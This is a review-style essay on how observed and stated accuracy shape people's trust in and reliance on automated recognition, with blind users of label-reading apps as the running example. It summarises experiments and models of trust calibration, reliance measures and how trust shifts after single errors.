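# How observed accuracy shapes trust in automated recognition, and what this means for assistive devices

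## Trust, reliance and the different meanings of accuracy

Automated recognition software names or describes what is in an image, sound or other signal. It reads print aloud, matches faces, captions speech and identifies objects in front of a phone's camera. Every such system makes mistakes, so users have to decide how far to act on each output. Earlier research on this decision, known as research on trust in automation, covered autopilots, ships and factory controllers. More recent work covers machine learning.

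Suppose a blind woman making dinner holds a tin in front of her phone, and an app identifies the contents as chopped tomatoes. If the app is wrong, she will discover the mistake when she opens the tin, and will have to find another. After dinner she holds up a medicine bottle and asks for the dose, which the app gives in the same voice. A mistake this time could make her seriously ill, and there is no step like opening the tin that would reveal it.

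One participant in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using an app that answers questions about photographs, trusted the app for food and clothing but turned to sighted people for medication. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the help page for a popular image-describing assistant, tells users not to scan medicines or read dosages with it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in automation*, the review on which most later models build. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable, and the agent may be a machine. The woman in the kitchen is uncertain because she cannot see the label, and vulnerable because a mistake will have consequences for her. Reliance is behaviour, in her case acting on the app's answer by opening the tin or swallowing the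 tablet. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

Trust and reliance often don't match. A person may trust a recognition app but not use it, because shaking a tin is a quicker way to identify what's inside. She may also distrust the app but act on its answer, because nobody else is home to ask. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same point about people who have to rely on a system they trust little. A trust rating is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

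Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe calibration as the accuracy of the trust judgement. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Resolution is poor if, for example, someone trusts an app that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right. Their third property, specificity, is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

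Trust in a reading aid should be specific to the task, and this matters especially for medicine bottles. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, cites an earlier test of two reading aids, Seeing AI and OrCam. The aids read 100% of the words correctly on flat print such as magazines, but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Newer models describe images better than those systems did, so the 13% figure may not apply to current apps. But a user who had judged those aids by how they read magazines would have trusted them about the right amount for magazines and far too much for pill bottles.

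Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for the behaviour that bad calibration can produce. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. With automated recognition, overreliance means acting on outputs the user should have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting outputs she should have accepted.

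Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, meaning reports of something absent, and to designers who ignore how rare the event is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a phone app for a deaf user detects 95% of smoke alarms but also mistakes 1% of other sounds for smoke alarms. If one sound in 10,000 is a smoke alarm, only about one alert in a hundred is real. Although the app classifies 99% of all sounds correctly, its owner will reasonably want to switch it off because almost all of its alerts are false.

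### Four kinds of accuracy

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which cases it covers. Actual accuracy is the share of outputs that are right in the conditions where a person uses the system, including her kitchen, its lighting and the way she holds the phone. She never learns this figure exactly. Stated accuracy is the figure she is given, usually from test data. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, point out that the two may differ because the data developers use to train and test a model can be very different from the data in real use.

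Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs among the cases whose results the user has learned. A blind user who has a device identify a tin learns whether it was right when she opens the tin, but she can check its reading of a medicine label only if a sighted person reads the label to her afterwards. Her observed accuracy is therefore largely a record of tins. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that talk of calibrated trust presupposes an oracle, a source that can judge whether outputs are correct. Opening a tin provides that check, but many outputs that blind people act on come without one, and users have difficulty finding the errors unaided.

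Perceived accuracy is her own estimate of how often the app is right. She may form it without having seen the app work, since people who have never seen a machine work commonly assume that it is perfect, according to Lucas and colleagues. Perceived accuracy is closely related to trust, but researchers can measure the two separately. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), for example, reports participants' belief in a model's accuracy alongside their trust ratings and their behaviour.

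Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that perceived accuracy was more strongly associated with trust (coefficient 0.49) than the feeling of understanding the system was (0.39). Respondents also reported how well their trust matched the system's performance. They may have badly misjudged this match, and, as Rehman acknowledges, their answers cannot establish calibration because the study did not measure how the systems performed.

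### Measures of trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is a rating scale. Yin and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted a model's predictions, from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). They also measured behaviour while participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, first alone and then with the model's prediction in view. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopted the model's answer.

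The switch fraction is a better sign of the system's influence than the agreement fraction. Suppose a user's first answers match the system's in 70 cases out of 100, and she switches to the system's answer in 15 of the other 30. Her agreement fraction is 85%, but her switch fraction is only 50%. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an equivalent measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person shifts an estimate towards the system's.

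All of this requires the person to have a first answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave one before they saw the advice. The woman with the tin often has none, so for her the nearest equivalent of switching is acting on the output without verifying it against another source, such as touch, a second app or a sighted person.

Raees and Papangelis also stress that neither fraction reflects whether the system was right. For example, an app might read 100 labels for each of two users and get 80 right. Ana accepts the 80 right readings and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben can't tell which are which and rejects every fifth reading, so he rejects right and wrong readings at the same rate.

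| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong readings accepted (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 80% |
| Share of wrong readings accepted | 0% | 80% |
| Share of right readings rejected | 0% | 20% |

Both agree with the app exactly as often as it is right, which looks like excellent calibration, but Ben has acted on 16 wrong labels. If the app's accuracy fell to 50%, he would still accept 80 labels in every 100, and 40 of those would be wrong.

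The last two rows of the table measure overreliance and underreliance, which the agreement fraction does not distinguish. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses stricter versions of these measures, counting only cases where the user initially disagrees with the system. Among these cases, overreliance is the share of wrong outputs to which the user switches, and underreliance is the share of right outputs to which she does not switch.

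Real participants can behave much like Ben. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI adviser that was right on 75% of trials, people overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials, made up of 20.8% in which the advice was right and 9.7% in which it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which is weak discrimination. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice on about 64% of trials, whereas always following the AI would have achieved 75%. Adding more detail to the advice raised their figure from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

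### When to check an output

Counting accepted errors has its own flaw, because it judges decisions in hindsight. Someone who acts on a reading with a 99% chance of being right has not obviously been foolish if it turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows the odds but not the answer. They split a person's shortfall into the loss from following the system too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. If Ana's record is the best attainable, Ben's loss comes entirely from following the system on the wrong occasions.

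For a user who is able to verify, the rational benchmark is short. Let p be the chance that this particular output is right, L the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of a reliable check. Acting without checking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Checking costs c whatever the result. Acting unchecked is therefore the better choice when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which rearranges to:

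p > 1 − c/L

We can measure the trouble caused by mistakes and by checking on the same scale for a tin of food and a medicine. If opening the wrong tin causes 2 units of trouble and checking causes 1, a user should open the tin unchecked whenever the app's probability of being right is above 0.5. If a wrong dose causes 1,000 units and checking, which now means finding a sighted person, causes 5, the threshold is 0.995. Suppose the app has a 95% chance of being right in both cases. Opening the tin unchecked then has an expected trouble of 0.1, against 1 for checking, while taking the medicine unchecked has an expected trouble of 50, against 5 for checking. She should check the medicine but not the tin, even though she is equally confident in the app both times, so the participant who trusted an app with food but not with medication was consistent.

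Meteorologists have used a similar calculation since the 1960s to decide when a forecast justifies protective measures, as Stephenson (2025) recounts in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. The machine-learning version is Chow's rule, which determines when a system should abstain, or decline to answer because its evidence is too weak. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value.

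A user can easily check whether the app is accurate enough for tins. If it were right half the time, it would read five in a row correctly only about 3% of the time, so five correct readings, checked by opening the tins, are fair evidence that it is right more than half the time. To show with similar confidence that its accuracy on medicine labels is above 0.995, she would need about 600 verified readings without an error, which is more than any ordinary user will ever collect.

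Richardson notes in *Predictability and economic value* that the forecasting version of the rule assumes that consequences can be expressed in numbers and that the user cares only about long-run average cost. Few people think about poisoning that way. Stephenson finds that, for a hazard that strikes one day in 30, the warning policy with the lowest average loss raises false alarms on 8% of safe days, while the policy that best limits extreme losses raises them on 23%. By the same reasoning, someone who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe should check more often than the threshold requires. The check also has to be reliable, because a second app that makes the same mistakes as the first is extra work for little benefit.

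In practice, a person acts on her own estimate of p. She sees how accurate the app is in her hands only through the cases where she learns whether it was right. From those cases, and from whatever the maker has told her, she forms a belief about how often the app is right and an attitude towards it, and then she acts on its answer or checks it. An error at any step carries through to the next. She may stop using a good app because it misread one tin, or keep using a poor one to read her medicine because she never discovers its mistakes.

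## What happens to trust when users are shown a system's accuracy

A system's stated accuracy may differ from the accuracy a user observes. A maker may advertise 95% accuracy based on laboratory tests, while the owner finds that the product is right 80% of the time at home. Yin and colleagues ran three experiments to separate the effects of stated and observed accuracy. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting any data.

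The participants were laypeople from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of 40 cases, participants read the profile of a real person who had attended a speed-dating event. The profile gave the person's age and field of study, what they valued in a partner, and how they had rated one particular date. Participants predicted whether the person would want to see that date again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer. After the first 20 cases, a single screen showed participants their own score on those cases and the model's. They never learned which individual predictions were right.

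| | People | Stated accuracy | Model's score on the first 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% |
| Experiment 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% |
| Experiment 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% |

### The effect of a stated figure

In Experiment 1 everyone saw the same predictions, and only the stated accuracy differed. To do this without deception, the researchers built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed-daters, then chose 40 cases on which all four made the same prediction.

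Before the score screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read that it was 60% or 70% accurate. People who had read no accuracy figure behaved much like those who had read 60% or 70%.

Yin and colleagues report the size of this effect as eta-squared, the share of the variation between people that is associated with their group. It is calculated from two totals. The first is the sum of the squared differences between each person's figure and the overall average. The second is the same sum after replacing each person's figure with their group's average. Eta-squared is the second total divided by the first. For example, two people in one group might switch in 20% and 40% of disagreements, and two people in another group in 40% and 60%. The group averages are then 30% and 50%, and the overall average is 40%. The first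 total is 0.08 and the second is 0.04, so eta-squared is 0.5.

Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants in the switch fraction before the score screen (eta-squared = 0.061) and 1.4% after it (0.014). Because eta-squared is based on squares, it exaggerates the drop. Its square root, which compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of individuals, fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. For trust ratings, eta-squared also fell, from 0.049 to 0.008. After the screen, people who had read that the system was 70% accurate no longer differed detectably from people who had read 90% or 95%, although people who had read 60% still did.

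Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, but the bonus made no detectable difference. The bonuses could total at most $4, so the result is weak evidence about choices with serious consequences.

Whether users should rely less on a system's stated accuracy after trying it themselves depends on how closely their own cases resemble the test cases. If the cases are similar, a careful user should keep giving the stated figure most of the weight, because a figure from 500 test cases is uncertain by only a few percentage points, while 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If the cases differ, as when someone uses a reading aid tested on magazines to read pill bottles, her own 20 cases are better evidence despite their small number.

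Merely showing users an accuracy figure may also increase their reliance on a system. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's answers but no accuracy figure were right 62% of the time. Those who were also shown the true figure of 87% followed the model more often and were right 75% of the time.

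Lai and Tan then falsely told other groups that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Reliance fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell, and even people told 50% followed the model more than people given no figure. With two possible answers, a model that is right half the time does no better than guessing, so the 50% figure should have discouraged people from following it. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less, and no more than people given no figure.

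The speed-dating participants showed no such boost. Those who read that the model was 60% accurate followed it about as often as those who read no accuracy figure. The task may explain the difference. People had no idea how to spot a fake review, and may have taken any accuracy figure as a reason to let the model decide. Lai and Tan's groups were also small, with about 80 people each.

Expressing a percentage as a count out of ten seems to help people understand it, but they may still not use it well. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system or how well they and the system performed together.

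### Scores that contradict the stated figure

The 80% score in Experiment 1 was fairly close to all the stated figures. Experiment 2 used more extreme scores. Some participants saw a model that got 11 of the first 20 cases right, and others saw one that got all 20 right. Within each group, some had read a stated accuracy of 60% and others 90%.

Before the score screen, people again switched more when the stated accuracy was higher. This effect persisted among people who then saw a score of 100% (p = 0.0000016, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if stated accuracy had no effect). It was no longer detectable among people who saw a score of 55% (p = 0.52).

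People who had read 90% and then saw 55% had good reason to discard the stated figure, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20. People who had read 60% and then saw 100% had at least as much reason to discard theirs, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get all 20 right in only about one of every 27,000 sets. But they apparently didn't discard it, since they still followed the model less than people who had read 90%. A low stated accuracy may therefore reduce trust even after users see the model make no mistakes.

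In Experiment 3, however, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and the difference between them still affected reliance after a score of 55%. A stated figure therefore probably still has a small effect after a poor score. Yin and colleagues also point out that a gap between the stated figure and the score may surprise or confuse users, which could itself affect trust.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* reports a later experiment with 1,224 people that supports the general pattern. The experiment used the same task, with stated figures of 60% or 90% and scores of 55% or 95%. After people saw the score screen, a higher stated figure increased switching and trust ratings only if the score had been high.

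### How strongly people respond to the score

Experiment 2 could not isolate the effect of the score, because people who saw different scores had also worked on different cases. In the second half of Experiment 3, everyone saw the same 20 cases and the same predictions, 80% of which were right. Any difference in switching therefore came from what people had read or seen earlier.

People switched more often after a higher score, whichever stated figure they had read. The p-values were below one in a hundred million, which is very strong evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is. Yin and colleagues plot the average switch fractions without giving exact values, and on the plot they all lie between about 0.15 and 0.65.

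The larger follow-up gives a better estimate of the size of these effects. Raising the model's score from 55% to 95% increased the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations. If switching follows a bell curve, about 77% of the people who saw the high score switched more often than the average person who saw the low one. Raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the switch fraction by only 0.19 standard deviations. The supplement reports an eta-squared of 0.126 for the score and 0.009 for the stated accuracy.

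Earlier in the same experiment, a difference of 5.5 percentage points in the switch fraction corresponded to 0.17 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 32 points. If switching varied about as much between people in the second half, the 40-point rise in the score increased switching by about 24 points, or 6 points for every 10 points of observed accuracy. Each 10-point increase in stated accuracy added about 2 points.

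Trust ratings differed by 0.77 standard deviations depending on the accuracy score shown, about as much as behaviour did. Participants' estimates of the chance that each prediction was right differed less, by 0.45 standard deviations. This may be because the model's confidence score appeared beside each prediction and gave participants a number to start from.

Participants adjusted their trust in the right direction, but by less than they should have. In the second half of the follow-up, they were right about 63% of the time before they saw the model's answer, and the model was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, the model was right in about 70% of the disagreements. A participant who couldn't tell which of her own answers were likely to be right would therefore have done best to switch to the model's answer every time they disagreed. Yet in Experiment 3,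 even people who had seen a perfect score for the model kept their own answer in at least about a third of disagreements.

People were also responding partly to chance, because 20 cases are too few to pin down a model's accuracy. If many people each tried 20 cases with a model whose true accuracy was 80%, about one in five would see a score of 70% or lower, and about one in five would see 90% or higher. If switching rises by 6 points for every 10 points of observed accuracy, those who saw the high scores would follow the model's advice at least 12 points more often than those who saw the low ones. Yin and colleagues warn that a poor start could lead people to distrust an accurate model, and recommend that designers explain how uncertain a score on a few cases is.

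### Learning accuracy from individual results

Users of a recognition app aren't shown an accuracy score, so they have to judge the app by its individual results. In *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (2016), Yu, Taib and colleagues had participants do the same in a simulated factory that made drinking glasses. A warning light came on if the system classified a glass as faulty. For each glass, participants decided whether to pass or examine it, saw its true condition, and then rated their trust in the system. They worked through 30 glasses with each of four systems, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but they weren't told these rates.

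Trust in the perfect system reached its maximum after 13 glasses. Trust in the others took roughly 20 to 26 glasses to settle, and more accurate systems ended with higher ratings. Trust in the 70% system ended about a third of the way up the scale. *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), by Yu, Conway and colleagues, analyses the experiment more fully and reports a correlation of 0.9996 between accuracy and final trust, even though failures moved the ratings more than successes did.

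That correlation uses only four points, the average final rating for each system, so it is less impressive than it looks. It also can't show whether people trusted any system the right amount, because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that her lowest became 0 and her highest became 1. This preserves the order of the systems but removes the level of trust. The 21 people in the analysis had also all used the perfect system first, so they could judge the other three against an ideal standard, which someone with one app on her phone doesn't have.

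Reliance varied much less than trust. Participants followed all four systems more than 90% of the time, and by the end only the 70% system differed significantly from the perfect one. Yu and colleagues conclude that people stop accepting a system somewhere between 80% and 70% accuracy. But participants knew nothing about a glass except what the light indicated, so overriding a light that was right 70% of the time would on average have lost them points. It therefore made sense for them to keep following the 70% system most of the time, even though they trusted it little.

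People can also judge a system without feedback if they can work out the right answers themselves. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked participants to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones. The participants then saw the same tweets with labels from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw only the labels, and others also saw highlighted words as an explanation. This task is closer to recognition than the speed-dating task, because people can usually see whether a tweet is offensive.

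Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did in a study of three classifiers. Of 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers. Without explanations, average trust was 3.0 for the best classifier, 2.6 for the middle one and 2.0 for the worst. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.5, so the gap between best and worst was large. Explanations did not raise trust in any of the classifiers, and they lowered trust in the best one to 2.7.

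The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who reversed its labels would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it much less predictable than the best one (2.1 against 3.2). They seem to have rated it lower for its errors without noticing how consistent those errors were.

Participants' behaviour did not match their trust ratings. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. Without explanations, this happened in 6% of possible cases with the best classifier, 11% with the middle one and 9% with the worst. These percentages are unreliable, particularly for the best classifier, which made so few mistakes that each person had about one chance to be misled.

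More recently, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested advice given in conversation. In the first of their four preregistered experiments, 123 students answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. Depending on the student, the model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. The students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

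On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% even if it had been wrong on all four. They knew the always-wrong model had a poor record, because they rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the model that had always been right.

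Part of the explanation is that the researchers chose a fifth question on which the student had felt unsure. On the fourth question, which she had answered confidently, the corresponding figures were 95%, 54% and 35%. A user's doubts about her own answer can therefore matter as much as the system's record. The persuasive conversation probably contributed too, since a bare yes-or-no prediction contains no arguments. Jones and colleagues found that the adviser's record made no difference without feedback on the right answers.

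### Comparing the system with oneself

The score screen in the speed-dating experiments showed each participant's own result beside the model's, and this may have been what changed their trust. Yin and colleagues explored three comparisons participants might have made.

Average switching rose in all ten groups of Experiment 1, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If participants had been comparing the score with the stated accuracy, those people should have lost trust. However, in three of the four groups that had read 90% or 95%, the rise was too small to rule out chance.

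Participants might instead have compared their own score with the stated accuracy. If so, those who scored above the stated figure but below the model's 80% should also have lost trust. But among those who had read a stated accuracy of 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 points without a bonus and by 11 points with one. The remaining possibility was that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if its score was higher.

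The evidence for this is indirect, and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model, so almost nobody's trust should have fallen. Because everyone saw the score screen, practice or tiredness could explain some of the rise.

Experiment 2 also produced an exception. Among people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, those who had scored even lower than the model did not come to trust it more. Their disappointment in its accuracy may have offset the effect of seeing it do better than they did.

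If people do judge a system against their own ability, sighted and blind users may judge the same recognition app very differently. A sighted person can read almost any label correctly, so an app that is right 90% of the time will look poor to her. A blind person who has no other way to read the label will find the app far better than guessing, whether the label is on a tin or a medicine bottle. But she cannot tell from that comparison whether the app is accurate enough to rely on for the dose of a medicine.

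Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task. This could help a sighted person decide when to use an app, but a blind person can't test herself this way on a label she cannot see.

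## How single successes and errors change trust

A user's trust in a recognition app may rise a little when she opens a tin and finds that the app named it correctly, and may fall when she finds a mistake. Researchers who model these changes treat trust as a running estimate that each new result adjusts.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two numbers. Alpha (α) grows with every success she sees, and beta (β) grows with every failure. Her trust is alpha's share of the total:

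trust = α / (α + β)

The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve's average is alpha / (alpha + beta), and it becomes narrower as alpha + beta grows. The starting values of alpha and beta represent what the user expected before seeing the system work. Each success then adds a fixed weight, wₛ, to alpha, and each failure adds a fixed weight, w_f, to beta.

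Suppose a new user starts with an alpha of 6 and a beta of 4, so her trust is 0.60. She checks ten readings and finds eight right and two wrong. If successes and failures both add 1, alpha becomes 14, beta becomes 6, and her trust rises to 0.70. If each failure adds 2, beta becomes 8 and her trust rises only to 14/22, or 0.64. A larger starting total describes someone who is harder to persuade. If she had started at 60 and 40, her initial trust would also have been 0.60, but the same ten readings, with failures still adding 2, would have raised it only to 0.61.

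Single results matter less as experience grows. With failures counted double, one failure at the start takes her trust from 0.60 down to 0.50. After 100 readings, 80 of them right, her trust is 0.66 and another failure lowers it by only 0.01. Eventually her starting values stop mattering. If the system is right a share r of the time, her trust settles at:

r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

If a user counts each failure double, her trust in a system that is right 80% of the time will settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. More experience will not close the gap between 0.67 and 0.80. If she gives failures extra weight because a wrong reading hurts her more than a right one helps, and also demands more certainty before acting when an error would be harmful, she counts that harm twice.

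Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had flown four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The researchers predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes.

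Some people did not fit this pattern. Guo and Yang identify oscillators, whose trust swung widely, and disbelievers, whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports a decision tree that assigns people to the right type 70% of the time. That accuracy is less impressive if most people belong to one type, because always guessing that type would then be right more than half the time.

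### How little a short record proves

Trust can settle well before the evidence justifies it. If an app has read 16 out of 20 labels correctly, an exact calculation puts its true accuracy between 56% and 94%, a slightly wider range than the earlier estimate of 58% to 92%. The calculation excludes any accuracy that would make this result too unlikely. An app with a true accuracy of 56% would read 16 or more labels correctly in only about 1 of every 40 sets of 20, and an app with a true accuracy of 94% would read 16 or fewer correctly about as rarely.

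| Record | Plausible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 right out of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 8 right out of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 right out of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 right out of 100 | 71% to 87% |

All four records show 80% observed accuracy, but only the last would let a user tell a good app from a mediocre one. The ranges also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty readings of the same brand of soup are weaker evidence than the range implies, since an app that can read one of those labels can probably read them all.

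In a virtual-reality experiment in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged how reliable a simulated robot was before they had seen enough to know.

### Whether errors count for more than successes

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) measured how single successes and errors changed the trust of 50 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists used a pill recognition system to help them decide whether the pills in a vial matched the prescription, in each of 200 photographs. After each decision, they learned whether they and the system had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The system is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose photographs that lowered this to about 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

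Trust moved by 2.98 points on average after a correct output and by 15.80 points after an error. Much of the difference arises because correct outputs outnumbered errors by almost four to one, so the average fall had to be almost four times as large as the average rise for trust to stay level. The Beta model has the same property whatever the weights. Once trust has settled, the typical fall is r / (1 − r) times the typical rise, which is 3.8 at 79% accuracy. The pharmacists' ratio was 5.3. The excess may reflect a real bias against errors, or it may mean that trust was still declining.

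In the Beta model, extra weight on failures lowers the level at which trust settles, but that weight is difficult to measure. Someone whose trust settles at 0.67 with an 80% accurate system may be counting errors double, or she may just be cautious about using the top of a rating scale, and the model provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* makes a simpler comparison between a robot that always succeeded and one that always failed. Over five tasks, trust in the successful robot rose, but mostly in steps too small to detect individually. Trust in the failing robot fell detectably at most steps. This difference may also have arisen because trust in the successful robot was already fairly high after the first task and had little room to rise.

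The best-known claim about errors is that people abandon a machine after seeing it make one. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a visible error shocks them. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that newer research contradicts the older evidence for this expectation.

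Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how errors affected what people would pay to use an AI tool. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They could then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price rather than their bid, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

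Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance participants were bidding on would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing this well may have lowered all the bids. But even if such doubts had reduced the value of every chance by two-fifths, bids should still have fallen by 12 cents.

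Everyone in this experiment saw at least one error, so it cannot show how much the first error damaged trust, but it does show that people reacted weakly to later ones. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment reacted even more weakly. Most of them took a model's advice right after it had been wrong four times in a row.

An average can hide people who give up on the system immediately. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed engineers and students who had tried software that labels objects in photographs. One engineer said of the first error he noticed, "it destroyed my trust. And after that, I could not trust it".

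### Early and late errors

In the Beta model, an error has the same effect on the final values of alpha and beta whether it comes on the first reading or the last. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of errors affects people's trust. The 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and watched a classifier label 14 images.

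A control group saw no errors. Every other participant saw one false alarm, a harmless image that the classifier flagged as dangerous, so they all saw the same accuracy, 13 out of 14. The false alarm was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or somewhere in between.

Timing alone made little difference. Average trust at the end was 3.11 out of 5 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. A serious error on the last image did the most damage, leaving trust at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error in the same place. When the error came early, people's trust had time to recover. One participant wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

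The evidence is not strong. Freel and colleagues divided participants into 16 groups of about 23 people, and only those in the military role showed a clear effect. Without the control groups, the combined effect of seriousness and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants also gave their ratings right after the last image, when a final error was still fresh in their minds. Earlier robot experiments, which Freel and colleagues review, had mixed results on whether errors at the beginning or the end do more harm.

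### When accuracy changes

An app's accuracy can change after an update, or in winter, when the kitchen is darker. The Beta model assumes constant accuracy, and it adapts slowly because it gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose a user starts with parameters of 6 and 4, weights successes and failures equally, and sees 100 results from an app that is right 90% of the time. If the app then deteriorates until it is right only half the time, her trust is still 0.76 after 50 more results.

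She would adapt faster if each result moved her trust a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or towards 0 for a failure. Starting from 0.90, her trust would on average fall to about 0.55 within 20 results. But a single error would lower it from 0.90 to 0.81, even if the app had not changed.

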